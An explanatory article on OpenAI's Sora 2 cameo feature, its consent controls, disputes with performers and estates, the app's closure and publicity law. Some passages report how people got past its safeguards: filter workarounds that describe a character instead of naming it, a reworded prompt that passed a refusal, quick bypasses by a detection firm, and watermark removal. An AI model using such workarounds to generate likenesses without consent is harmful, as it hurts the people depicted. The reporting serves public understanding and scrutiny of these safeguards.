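# Sora 2 cameos: OpenAI's consent-based likeness feature and the disputes over it

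## What cameos were and how the consent controls worked

Sora was a social video app in which people could put themselves and one another into AI-generated clips. OpenAI released it on September 30, 2025, with Sora 2, the model that generated the clips and their sound from written descriptions. The app's most distinctive feature was the cameo, a stored copy of a user's face and voice. Users could put their cameo into any scene and permit other people to use it. OpenAI renamed cameos "characters" after a court order in November 2025 and closed the app on April 26, 2026.

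At first the app ran only on iPhones in the United States and Canada, and users needed an invitation. Its scrolling feed of ten-second videos closely resembled TikTok, according to Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network*. In OpenAI's launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the Sora team said the invitations were meant to make sure people arrived with their friends. OpenAI had been more guarded nine months earlier, in December 2024, when it opened the original Sora to the public but offered likeness features only as a pilot for a small group of early testers.

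A person's likeness is their recognizable appearance and voice. US state law gives people a right of publicity, which lets them control commercial use of their name and likeness, and in some states this right continues after death. An opt-in rule bars use of a likeness until the person agrees, while an opt-out rule allows it until the person or their representative objects.

When Sora launched, living people had to opt in before their faces and voices could be used. Copyrighted characters were opt-out, so rights holders had to ask OpenAI to remove them, as Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* reported. *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama* (Field, 2025) described how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a retreat from the opt-out rule after days of videos showing SpongeBob as a Nazi and Pikachu as a criminal.

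### From recording to revocation

A user recorded a cameo once, inside the app. *OpenAI made a TikTok for deepfakes*, a Verge article from the day after launch, reports that the user moved their head in different directions and spoke a sequence of numbers that the app supplied. This gave the model several views of the face and a sample of the voice. It also made it harder to enroll somebody else, since old footage of a celebrity or a former partner would not include the right numbers. VentureBeat reported that presenters at the launch livestream spoke of "verification challenges" against impersonation. From the short recording, Platformer's reviewer got a surprisingly good likeness of face and body, but a voice that sounded right only some of the time.

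The user then chose who could use the cameo. *Characters*, OpenAI's page on the feature under its later name, lists four settings: "Only me", "People I approve", "Mutuals" (accounts that follow each other) and "Everyone".

Owners of a likeness gave permission to people rather than to individual videos. A friend with access could type any prompt that OpenAI's content rules allowed, and the owner learned about the video afterwards. Axios wrote that the owner got a notification and could then approve the use or delete the video. OpenAI's launch post and safety note don't mention owners clearing each video in advance, so "approve" probably meant letting a finished video stand.

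OpenAI stated in its safety note, *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), that cameo owners could always see videos containing their cameo, including drafts that other people had generated but not yet published. Owners could delete or report any of these videos. They could also separately revoke another person's access at any time, which ended that person's use of the cameo.

OpenAI employees told reporters that the person depicted was a "co-owner" of the video. According to *OpenAI's new social video app will let you deepfake your friends*, The Verge's launch-day report, a co-owner could delete the video or revoke other people's access once it existed. The term meant less than it does in property law, as it didn't give the person a say over the prompt or a share of any earnings.

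Leaving Sora altogether was harder. In launch week, deleting a Sora account meant also deleting the user's ChatGPT account, and the user could not sign up again with the same email address or phone number, according to the review *I’ve fallen into Sora’s slippery slop*. OpenAI said it was working on a fix.

### The layers behind the controls

The permission settings protected people who had recorded a cameo, and OpenAI relied on a block to protect everyone else. "If you haven't uploaded a cameo, your likeness can't be used," the company wrote in a launch release quoted in *OpenAI’s new social video app will let you deepfake your friends*. According to OpenAI's safety document, the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), Sora was to refuse text prompts for public figures and block any video of a real person who had not consented through the cameo feature. OpenAI also restricted uploads of videos and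 of photos showing realistic-looking people, which closed the most obvious way around the recording step. It exempted dead people from the block.

OpenAI set stricter rules for outside developers. A week after launch, it released a preview of Sora 2 through its API, which let other companies' software use the model. *Sora 2 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the restrictions, which prohibited videos of real people and input images with human faces. A developer had opened the thread to ask for cameos, because cameos kept a person's appearance consistent from one clip to the next.

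Two rounds of automatic checks backed up the block. Before generation, classifiers (models that sort content into allowed and forbidden kinds) examined the prompt and any accompanying image. After generation, a second set scanned the video frames, a transcript of the audio and a text description of the scene. At that stage OpenAI also ran what it called a reasoning monitor, a model trained to apply its content policies, to catch what the first round missed. Videos of real people went through further classifiers for nonconsensual nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud.

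The checks could block harmless requests. *I've fallen into Sora's slippery slop* reports that Sora refused to make a video of its reviewer "running through a meadow" because it might be "suggestive or racy", but accepted the request when "running" was changed to "frolicking". OpenAI tested all the safeguards together on thousands of adversarial prompts and conceded that some violations might still get through. To deal with those, it used reporting buttons in the app, human reviewers, and penalties that users could contest.

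OpenAI barred children under 13 from all its products and applied stricter moderation to users it believed to be under 18. If a classifier detected a possible minor in an upload or a cameo recording, every later video based on that material had to meet a stricter threshold. The company also limited how others could use a teenager's likeness, kept teen profiles out of adults' recommendations and prevented adults from starting conversations with teens. Many of these protections depended on estimating ages correctly, and OpenAI said it was still investing in age prediction.

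The last layer was provenance signals, which identify a video as AI-made. At launch, every Sora video carried a visible watermark, which moved around the picture in downloaded copies. Each file also contained C2PA metadata, an industry-standard signature that records where a file came from. OpenAI also kept internal image and audio search tools that could trace a clip back to Sora. These measures allowed viewers, other platforms and OpenAI to recognize a Sora video after it had left the app, but they did not stop anyone from making or sharing one.

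### An invented example

Suppose Ruth records a cameo, chooses "People I approve" and approves one friend, Colin. Colin asks Sora for a video of Ruth losing a pie-eating contest and crying about it. The prompt breaks no content rule and Colin has permission, so Sora generates the clip, runs its second round of checks and puts the result in Colin's drafts. Ruth gets a notification, watches the draft, dislikes it and deletes it, even though Colin made it and hasn't shared it. She then removes Colin from her list, so he can no longer use her cameo in new videos.

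Everything has worked as OpenAI described. Ruth could not refuse the pie contest video before it was made, but she saw it early and removed it.

Now suppose that Colin publishes the clip while Ruth is asleep, and a stranger downloads it and posts it on another platform. In the morning Ruth deletes the video from Sora and revokes Colin's access, but the stranger's copy stays up. OpenAI could not delete files from another company's site, so Ruth must ask that site to take the clip down. The watermark may show viewers that the scene never happened, if nobody has removed it. Field reported that within a week of launch Altman acknowledged to reporters that people were "already finding ways to remove it". On its later page, OpenAI ruled out downloads of drafts that contained someone's character. That made copying harder, but Colin could still have filmed his own screen.

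Ruth's choice of audience therefore mattered more than any later step. No other user could have made the clip if she had chosen "Only me", but under "Everyone" she would have had to watch for unwanted videos from all users.

### What OpenAI changed

Many users wanted something between those two settings. They were happy to let strangers use their cameo, but Altman told reporters that "they don't want their cameo to say offensive things". This surprised Altman, who had expected people to want either a public cameo or none at all, and the launch settings reflected that expectation. 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits* reported that users "initially had almost no control" over what others did with a cameo once they had shared it, and people could make someone's cameo voice political views opposite to that person's own.

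On October 5, five days after launch, Sora team lead Bill Peebles announced user-set restrictions. In the cameo preferences, users could write instructions in ordinary language, such as a ban on political commentary or on a particular word. They could also request details; Thomas Dimson of OpenAI suggested a "#1 Ketchup Fan" cap in every video, according to *Sora provides better control over videos featuring your AI self*, a Verge article on the update. The restrictions gave owners their first control over content before a video was generated. But they depended on how Sora interpreted them, and people could disagree about whether a clip was political commentary. Peebles said the team was still working to make the restrictions more robust.

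On October 29, OpenAI extended the feature to pets, toys, drawings and invented figures, calling these "character cameos". A user uploaded a few seconds of footage or reused an old Sora video, then named the character and described how it should behave. Each character had its own permissions, separate from those for the user's own likeness. Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* (2025) lists the usual four settings and a fifth, "Everyone" with specific sets of users excluded. Creating a character didn't require the spoken-number test, so users could have used this route to add other people's faces. OpenAI ruled this out in its release notes, writing that character cameos were "not for real people" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora*, 2025).

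BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* (2025) reported that on the same day OpenAI temporarily let people in the United States, Canada, Japan and Korea join without an invitation. OpenAI's system card had listed limited invitations as one of its precautions.

OpenAI soon used the name "characters" for people as well. Silberling (2025) reported in *OpenAI learned the hard way that Cameo trademarked the word ‘cameo’* that a federal judge temporarily barred OpenAI from using the word "cameo" in Sora on November 21. OpenAI then changed its older pages too, so the launch post and safety note of September 30 now use "characters", although the feature did not yet have that name. The system card still uses "cameo".

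OpenAI later added Strict mode, a ready-made set of restrictions that limited major changes to a person's appearance, kept them out of embarrassing scenes, and held traits such as gender presentation and religion broadly constant. OpenAI described it as a tighter guardrail against users the owner didn't follow, so it suited people who had opened their likeness to everyone. The October restrictions had required each user to foresee what might go wrong and write it down. Strict mode covered the most likely complaints in a single setting, which users still had to turn on.

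*Creating with Sora safely* (2026), OpenAI's revised safety statement of March 23, includes some less prominent changes. Blocking an account now also stopped it from using the blocker's character; the launch note had mentioned only profiles and messages. Users could upload photos of real people after attesting that those people had consented. OpenAI had promised a visible watermark on all outputs in the launch note, but now promised one on "many". Published videos featuring a character still always carried the watermark, but ChatGPT Pro subscribers could download clips featuring only their own character without it.

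### The closure

One day after that statement, on March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced it was shutting down Sora. The Guardian's *Tech firm ‘says goodbye’ to Sora* quoted the company's post on X: "What you made with Sora mattered, and we know this news ..." The app and website closed on April 26 and the API on September 24.

OpenAI's help page with these dates, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, gives no reason for the decision. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a great deal of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it, and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate its staff and chips on fewer things. The Decoder reported that coding tools and business customers would benefit. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, in the newsletter The Batch, adds that the Sora team had proposed a new video model to run inside ChatGPT, but the company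 balked at the cost of training it.

The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, Axios noted, citing TechCrunch. The closure ended a deal under which Disney was to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the Sora researchers would keep working on simulations of the physical world for robotics.

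OpenAI still held recordings of its users' faces and voices. On its help page, it promised to "permanently delete any data associated with your use of Sora" after the service had ended and any final export period had passed. Read plainly, that covers stored likenesses, although OpenAI did not mention them separately or set a date for the deletion. It also invited users to export the content they had created. That content could include videos featuring other people's characters, and the help page has no rule on whether users could export those.

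## Did the controls protect living people?

OpenAI's case for cameos rested on a comparison with other deepfake tools, many of which will animate any photograph, and the person in it may never find out. Sora required that person to record themselves first, showed them every draft that used their cameo, and let them withdraw permission at any time. In its launch note, OpenAI described the goal as control over one's likeness "end-to-end". Nita Farahany, a law professor who recorded a cameo to make a video for her class, writes that 90 to 95 percent of deepfake videos created since 2018 are nonconsensual pornography of women. Compared with that, an app that let people delete videos of themselves was an improvement, even if some misuse got through.

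Critics responded that the controls failed to protect people who had never joined and did too little for those who had. The two sides disagreed about whether Sora actually kept people who had not agreed out of its videos, and whether agreeing once meant accepting every video that followed.

### Celebrities who opted in

Jake Paul, a boxer and online personality, let other Sora users put him in their videos. Their videos showed him giving makeup tutorials, shoplifting from Taco Bell and holding up a 7-Eleven. On October 8, 2025, he posted a video in which he threatened to sue people who made such clips while he clumsily put on makeup. The next day he announced that videos of him had drawn more than a billion views in six days, according to Scientific American's *Jake Paul’s Sora Stunt Previews Risks and Rewards of a Deepfake Marketplace*.

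Paul's enthusiasm is weak evidence that the controls satisfied performers in general, because he was an investor in OpenAI and, as Siegler (2025) noted, had advised the Sora team on the launch. The billion views were Paul's own figure, and Siegler took it to include copies on TikTok and other networks. Paul still had a sensible reason to join, since he makes money from attention and strangers' videos were bringing him more of it.

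OpenAI hoped to let people charge for the use of their likenesses. On October 30, Sora team lead Bill Peebles wrote that rights holders might get "the option to charge extra for cameos of beloved characters and people", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI now sells extra Sora credits for $4*. Scientific American described a possible market in which owners would set a price and rules, such as no nudity, and collect a royalty for each use. Everyone who profited would then have a reason to stop unauthorized copies. But the magazine warned that a person could earn royalties and still suffer from a malicious prompt, and people can't change a stolen face as they would a leaked password.

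### The critics' case

Hollywood's talent agencies objected soon after the launch. Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) quotes a United Talent Agency statement that using its clients' property "without consent, credit or compensation is exploitation, not innovation". Another agency, WME, told OpenAI that all of its clients would opt out, according to Lee and Masunaga's *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights*.

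OpenAI's policy excluded living people by default, so WME's clients should not have needed to opt out. But two people familiar with the talks told Lee and Masunaga that, before the launch, OpenAI had said Sora would include actors unless they opted out. OpenAI disputes this and says it always intended to give actors control. The system card, dated launch day, required explicit opt-in, which supports OpenAI's account of its written policy but doesn't show what executives said in earlier meetings.

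SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also objected to OpenAI leaving rights holders to find uses of their own material. Its national executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said they could not feasibly find every use. Michigan Public reported that the actress Chaley Rose didn't want Sora to use her image without permission, but also wanted "to actually be the one doing the acting". Permission settings could not give her that, because the software generated the performance in a cameo video.

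In a letter of November 10, *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called on OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2. It accused the company of asking "forgiveness, not permission" and of rushing out a product without adequate guardrails. Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI had cracked down on videos of public figures only after an outcry from the actors' union and the families of dead celebrities. Public Citizen did not test Sora, so its charges depend on the accuracy of the press reports it used as evidence.

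### Bryan Cranston

The performers' best example was Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*. He had not agreed to appear in Sora, yet at launch the model reproduced his face and voice. Lee and Masunaga describe one clip in which a synthetic Michael Jackson takes a selfie video with him. OpenAI's rules allowed depictions of Jackson, who is dead, but not of Cranston, so Sora should have refused to make the clip.

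Cranston took the matter to SAG-AFTRA. On October 20, he and the union issued a joint statement with OpenAI, United Talent Agency, Creative Artists Agency and the Association of Talent Agents. In the statement, which appears in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), they confirmed that Sora had generated Cranston's voice and likeness "in some outputs" without consent or compensation. OpenAI expressed regret for what it called unintentional generations. The union described this as an apology, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*.

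OpenAI said it had strengthened its guardrails for people who had not opted in, and it promised to respond quickly to complaints. All the parties endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would bar others from using performers' voices and likenesses without permission. Cranston thanked OpenAI. Sean Astin, the union's president, called the outcome "a positive resolution" but said the opt-in policy "must be durable" and that he wanted the protections written into law.

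It is hard to say what changed inside Sora. Tom's Guide noted that OpenAI had not explained the new guardrails, and the joint statement doesn't include the number of Cranston videos or any test results from before and after the fix. The complaint got results within three weeks of launch, but Cranston is a famous actor who had a union and a major agency behind him, while most people had only the report button.

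### Did the block hold?

Cranston's likeness was not the only one to get past the controls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that clips that evaded the likeness protections were among the videos that became popular on Sora soon after its release. The deepfake-detection company Reality Defender told TIME that it had bypassed Sora's safeguards against impersonation within 24 hours.

Some Sora users noticed the gaps too. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 254 comments under 41 Sora videos. Some commenters scolded creators for using celebrities' faces without consent, and one asked how Sora could have allowed a video that broke its guidelines. Others shared ways to get around the filters. To get Lois Griffin from *Family Guy*, one user advised asking for a "white female with orange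 hair". The same method might work for a real actor if a filter depended on names. The researchers chose only videos with at least ten comments and read only English ones, so their sample can't show how common unauthorized likenesses were.

OpenAI's system card contains the nearest thing to a measurement. OpenAI ran thousands of prompts that testers had designed to produce forbidden content through a "helpful-only" version of the model, built to comply with requests, and graded the resulting videos. It then checked how many of the unsafe videos Sora's filters blocked and how many of the harmless ones they let through. The results for sexual content were as follows.

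| Test videos | Unsafe videos blocked | Unsafe videos missed, per 1,000 | Harmless videos let through | Harmless videos blocked, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a likeness | 98.40% | 16 | 97.60% | 24 |
| Not using a likeness | 96.04% | about 40 | 96.20% | 38 |

The filters did better on both counts when a video used a likeness, which fits OpenAI's claim that it applied extra safeguards to real people. But OpenAI did not say how many videos each category contained, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

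These numbers don't show how often Sora made such videos in daily use, which depended on how often people tried. If one in every 1,000 videos reaching the filters was sexual and used a likeness, a 1.6% miss rate would let through 16 such videos per million. If the share were one in 100, it would let through 160. Users could also try again. If every attempt had an independent 1.6% chance of getting past the filters, 43 attempts would give a user about an even chance of at least one success. The free allowance in October was 30 videos a day. Real attempts are not independent, prompt filters would have stopped some earlier, and OpenAI penalized violators. Even so, a small miss rate protects less against a persistent user than it first seems to.

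The test also did not measure consent. Graders judged whether a video was unsafe, regardless of whether the person in it had agreed to appear. OpenAI's other test categories covered self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism. The clip of Michael Jackson taking a selfie video with Bryan Cranston fits none of these categories, so the filters could have scored 100% on every test and still allowed it.

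If a clip got through, viewers relied on the watermark to recognize it as fake. By October 7, a week after launch, the news site 404 Media had reported that watermark removers had flooded the web. Citing that report, Public Citizen wrote that free online tools could remove the mark in under four minutes. In December, critics quoted in Business & Human Rights Centre's *OpenAI responds to concerns about Sora's alleged generation of dehumanising ICE raid* (2025) said that hiding the watermark was "incredibly easy". OpenAI could try to trace a clip with its internal search tools, but the person in the clip could not use them. Critics quoted by the Business & Human Rights Centre argued that controls inside the app were insufficient because ordinary people had "no scalable way to detect or challenge misuse" across the open web.

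OpenAI had the data to check whether the block worked, but its system card and safety notes don't report how often living people appeared in Sora videos without permission. Reviewers could estimate that rate by taking a random sample of videos, including drafts, and checking whether each recognizable living person had given the video's creator permission at the time. Comparing samples from before and after October 20 would show whether the new guardrails helped.

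### Did one permission cover every later video?

The journalist Taylor Lorenz wrote that a "psychotic stalker" was using Sora to make videos of her. Futurism mentioned her case in connection with people who had not opted in. If she had not opted in, the block on depicting such people failed. But if she had recorded a cameo and opened it to everyone, the permission system allowed the videos as designed, and even a perfect block would not have stopped them.

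The worst reported misuse of open cameos was sexual. According to Public Citizen, which cited Katie Notopoulos' reporting in Business Insider, users made fetish videos of women who had opted into the cameo feature. The themes included pregnancy, body inflation, giantesses and "vore", a fetish about being swallowed. The videos contained no nudity, so a nudity filter would not have blocked them. The women had agreed to let other people use their faces, which is not the same as agreeing to appear in fetish videos.

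Restricting a cameo to friends did not prevent unwelcome videos. A Washington Post writer, in an account reposted by AllMind AI, described videos in which friends had shown the writer being arrested for drunk driving, burning an American flag and confessing to eating toenail clippings. "I laughed. Then I got scared," the writer recalled. OpenAI's content rules allowed many such videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, in the Post's tests, Sora made videos of real people dressed as Nazi generals.

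Owners chose who could use their likeness, but those who chose "Everyone" were agreeing to requests that strangers had not yet thought of. Owners could also delete any video they disliked, though Farahany notes that a shared clip can do harm even if the owner removes it later. OpenAI's addition of user-written restrictions and Strict mode also suggests that one permission was not enough.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many owners had such experiences. Shen and colleagues recorded commenters' unease, including one remark that it "feels wrong to make people say things they never said", but did not interview the people depicted. Ekō, a corporate accountability group, used four new accounts registered to 13- and 14-year-olds to make 22 harmful videos, including scenes of school shootings, drug abuse and self-harm, according to Futurism. Sora also recommended violent and racist videos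 to the accounts. The test exposed weak content rules, which cameo owners also depended on, but it didn't examine consent.

A better study would show cameo owners a random sample of the videos other people had made of them and ask which they would have approved beforehand. If owners approved nearly all of them, one permission was probably enough for most people. The study would need to separate results by audience setting and by gender, since Public Citizen argues that women bear most of the harm from sexualized content. OpenAI's records of deletions and revoked permissions would help, but they would not cover copies on other sites or owners who never checked their drafts.

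### Photos of other people

When Sora launched, users could not turn photos that included people into videos, Axios reported. By March 23, 2026, OpenAI allowed this if uploaders attested that they had consent from the people pictured and held the rights to the image. OpenAI presented the feature as a way to make videos from photos of family and friends.

OpenAI's safety statement from that day doesn't give a start date for uploads, and the exact date remains unconfirmed. *Sora Now Allows Real‑Person Photo Uploads for Video Generation*, an undated AI Engineering blog post, reports that uploads opened to eligible users "this week", sometime after the Chinese company ByteDance released a rival video model, Seedance 2.0.

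Under the new rule, the person uploading a photo vouched for the consent of everyone in it, whereas people had proved their own consent to a cameo by making the recording. A stalker could vouch as easily as a friend could. People in the photos might not have had Sora accounts, and OpenAI promised only those with characters, its new name for cameos, that they could see drafts and revoke access. For everyone else, Sora had become more like the photo-animating tools that had compared poorly with cameos.

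OpenAI responded that it limited these videos more tightly than those made with characters. It applied still stricter limits to images of children and young-looking people, and it put a watermark on every such video that users shared. The limits may have been severe in practice, since the AI Engineering post reports that only a small fraction of uploads passed the filters in one blogger's trial. The post also mentions a "stylized processing" step, which the blogger believed altered faces slightly so that they were not exact copies.

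Strict filters could make an unauthorized video less harmful, but they could not detect whether the person in the photo had agreed to it. Finding that out would require asking a sample of the people depicted. Comparing complaint rates for photo videos and character videos would be easier, but it would probably make the photo rule look safer than it was, because character owners could see every draft, while someone in an uploaded photo might never learn about the video.

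## Videos of the dead and who may decide

Sora's opt-in rule covered only living people, so anyone could type in a dead actor's name and get a clip without asking the family or estate. About two weeks after launch, Nusca (2025) reported in *Sora videos of deceased celebrities spark backlash* that OpenAI required consent from living public figures but not for "historical figures".

OpenAI's launch documents did not mention an exemption for the dead. The system card described a block on public figures and real people, and the safety note mentioned only one exception, for public figures who used the cameo feature themselves. Martin Luther King Jr. was a real person and a public figure, so on a plain reading both documents ruled out videos of him. OpenAI may have meant only living people all along, or it may have settled on the exemption late, but in either case families had no warning.

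Users exploited the gap immediately. The Public's Radio described clips in which King stole from a grocery store, sped away from police and said crude or racist things. Other users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. Another video showed Abraham Lincoln on a television set, overjoyed to hear that he was not the father.

### The families object

On October 6, 2025, Zelda Williams asked people on Instagram to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the comedian Robin Williams, who died in 2014 (Fortune, 2025). "It's NOT what he'd want," she wrote, and she accused the people making the videos of turning human lives into "over-processed hotdogs". Silberling (2025), in *You can't libel the dead*, thought it was probably no coincidence that her post came days after Sora's release.

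Bernice King, Martin Luther King Jr.'s youngest child, replied on X, "I concur concerning my father." Kelly Carlin, daughter of the comedian George Carlin, wrote that fighting the videos of her father was "overwhelming, and depressing", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). She was getting emails about them every day. Malcolm X's daughter Ilyasah Shabazz, who was two when he died, told The Washington Post that the clips were "deeply disrespectful and hurtful".

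There is less evidence that two other families objected, those of the basketball player Kobe Bryant and the actor Paul Walker. Some accounts list both families among the objectors and cite Axios, but the Axios report mentions neither man. Bryant died in a helicopter crash in 2020, and People of Color in Tech's *MLK And Malcolm X’s Daughters Slam AI Depictions Of The Dead* (2025) reported a Sora video involving him and a helicopter.

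### The King block and the opt-out

OpenAI first offered estates an opt-out on October 8. A spokesperson told Axios that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask OpenAI to keep those figures' likenesses out of Sora cameos. OpenAI did not tell Axios what counted as recent.

Eight days later, late on Thursday, October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced a block on videos of King. (Some copies of the post show October 17, probably because of time zones.) Bernice King had contacted OpenAI on behalf of the estate, a corporation called King, Inc. In a joint statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI blocks Sora 2 users from using MLK Jr.'s likeness*, they said OpenAI had "paused" depictions of King while it strengthened its guardrails for historical figures. They gave no end date, and Engadget's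 *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) reported that it was unclear whether the pause was permanent.

The statement also repeated the offer to estates, but without the word "recently" (Valinsky, 2025, *OpenAI’s Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained*). King had been dead for 57 years, so the earlier wording could hardly have covered him. OpenAI seems to have dropped the limit, but it didn't announce a change and never published a cutoff.

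OpenAI was also unclear about who could make a request. The October 8 offer was open to "authorized representatives or owners of their estate", and the October 16 version was nearly identical. OpenAI did not explain how it would check a claim or what it would do if heirs disagreed. An anonymous Hollywood agency executive said there was no formal process and that attempts to opt out had been "slow and cumbersome", according to The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora*. No Film School's *Sora 2 Bans Celebrity Deepfakes After SAG, Bryan Cranston Complaints* noted that some public figures have no surviving family or estate.

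Estates with lawyers did get OpenAI to act. OpenAI removed videos of Michael Jackson after his estate reportedly made a copyright claim, according to the BBC's *Has the AI dead celebs trend gone too far?*, and by November Fortune listed the children's television host Mister Rogers among the figures OpenAI had restricted. But these blocks applied only to individual names. The October 20 agreement with Bryan Cranston strengthened protection for living performers but did not change the general rule for the dead.

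### Dignity, history and permission

The families' case rests on two harms, distress to living relatives and damage to the dead person's reputation. Constance de Saint Laurent, a professor at Maynooth University, said in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle* that suddenly receiving videos of a dead relative would be "traumatizing". A video of Bryant and a helicopter, for example, could badly hurt his widow even though it conveys little about him. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that lifelike footage of things someone never did can erode a reputation built over a lifetime, and the dead can't respond.

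This argument is weaker when the subject is a politician. Richard Nixon died in 1994 and his daughters survived him. A video of Nixon erasing tapes while denying it might upset them, but it is a joke about how a president used his power. If grief were enough to block it, the families of the powerful could stop much political satire for a generation. The families who objected to videos of their relatives could reply that most of them were asking for decency. Zelda Williams appealed to the people making the videos, and such a request needs no exception for satire because nobody has to obey it.

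OpenAI's free speech argument starts from that joke. Writers, cartoonists and impressionists have never needed permission from a president's children to depict him, and a teacher might want Lincoln to explain the Emancipation Proclamation to a class. Blocking depictions of real people also carries a political risk. Consequence's *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* described a possible future in which half the companies with image generators would allow mockery only of Democrats, out of fear of President Trump, and the other half would block all depictions of real people.

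But OpenAI applied the free speech argument oddly. It blocked satire of living politicians, who hold power now, but allowed satire of dead ones. In its joint statement with King's estate, it also wrote that public figures and their families should have the final say over their likenesses. It is hard to see why families had no say by default if they should have control, or why a letter from an estate settled the matter if free speech should prevail.

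An invented speech by a dead comedian is harder for OpenAI to defend than the Nixon joke. In January 2024, before Sora was released, the makers of a comedy podcast called *Dudesy* released an hour-long special in an imitation of George Carlin's voice. According to Nover's *Will comedy deepfakes generate laughs or lawsuits?*, Kelly Carlin, who manages her father's estate, had not given permission. She responded by pointing listeners to his 14 real specials (Fortune, 2024). The makers openly presented the show as an imitation, so it deceived few people who watched from the start. Even so, an hour of new "Carlin" material competes with Carlin's own work and puts opinions in his mouth about events he didn't live to see. The estate sued, and the makers settled that April by agreeing to take the special down, so no court ruled on whether they had a right to make it.

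Supporters of prior consent want OpenAI to ask the estate first. Rosenberg argues in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that an opt-out makes estates search the internet for misuse and then request removal. By then, most of the audience may have seen the clip. Waiting for complaints also suits the company, since there could be "little legal downside to just letting things ride", as Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR. A system for licensing the likenesses of the dead already exists. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that a film production cast a digital James Dean in 2019, 64 years after his death. The Ankler's *Identity Is the New Piracy* reports that the estates of Marilyn Monroe and Albert Einstein use Loti AI, a company that works on both finding deepfakes and making money from likenesses.

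Without a time limit, a consent rule would forbid every video of Lincoln, because his last undisputed descendant died in 1985 and nobody could give permission. Nixon's heirs could approve only the flattering videos of him. An estate's consent also doesn't guarantee dignity. In 2018 King's estate licensed a recording of one of his sermons for a Super Bowl truck commercial, although King had warned his listeners in that sermon about advertisers who persuade people to buy cars. A consent rule would have to expire at some point and allow satire, as California's law now does.

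### What the law gives the dead

In the United States, control of a dead person's likeness depends mostly on state law, and whether heirs have any rights often depends on the law of the place where the person lived. In *Cairns v. Franklin Mint* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over Princess Diana merchandise because British law recognized no right to control the use of a person's likeness after death. A similar claim over Sora videos of her would probably have failed too. Defamation law is also of little help because it generally protects only the living.

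California's right of publicity lasts for 70 years after death. It originally covered merchandise and advertising, according to the digest in the California Legislature's *AB 1836* (2024), and exempted expressive works such as plays, books and films. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, also titled *AB 1836*, a use inside a film could still break the law if it amounted to an advertisement. Most Sora clips would have been exempt under those rules because they were audiovisual works that were not used to sell anything.

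The legislature narrowed the exemption with AB 1836, which took effect on January 1, 2025, nine months before Sora 2. The bill added a separate rule for digital replicas, meaning highly realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or likeness. Wolff's *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law* explains that anyone who "produces, distributes, or otherwise makes available" such a replica in an expressive audiovisual work needs prior consent from the rights holder. A violator owes $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater. The text doesn't specify whether someone who made a hundred clips of one person would owe $10,000 or $1 million.

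AB 1836 has broad exceptions. The statute exempts news, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and the law firm Davis+Gilbert also mentions fleeting uses. Documentary or historical portrayals are exempt too, unless their makers intend to pass them off as authentic recordings and succeed. The Nixon joke would be safe. The Carlin special would be a closer call, because its makers would have to show that it parodied Carlin or commented on something, rather than simply imitating him.

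Older case law supports the same conclusion. Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, a guide to state laws, lists *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001) among California's leading cases. An artist sold T-shirts with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, and the state's supreme court ruled for the owner of their rights because the drawing added too little to a plain likeness. Free speech protects a work that transforms the likeness into the artist's own expression. A Sora user might argue that an absurd scene transforms the likeness enough, while an estate would reply that the software makes the face and voice as literal as it can.

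New York's equivalent, section 50-f of its Civil Rights Law, lasts 40 years and covers only New York residents who died on or after May 29, 2021. Its digital-replica rule originally protected performers in scripted works and musical performances. The rule applied when viewers were likely to think the use was authorized, and a conspicuous disclaimer was a defense. On December 11, 2025, two months after the King block, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that her office described as requiring consent from heirs or executors for commercial use of a dead person's likeness. Even with the amendment, the law doesn't cover King, Williams, Carlin, Bryant or Walker, because they died before the cutoff date.

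Georgia's rule comes from a dispute over King. American Heritage Products had sold plastic busts of him without permission, and the King Center sued. A federal court asked the Georgia Supreme Court whether state law gave heirs a right to object. In *Martin Luther King, Jr., Center for Social Change v. American Heritage Products* (1982), the court held that the right of publicity survives death and passes to heirs, even if the person never made money from it. The court reasoned that someone who avoided exploiting their image in life deserved at least as much protection after death as someone who had sold it. It did not say how long the right lasts. One justice, Charles Weltner, agreed that the King Center should win but objected to the new right, partly because he feared it would restrict free expression.

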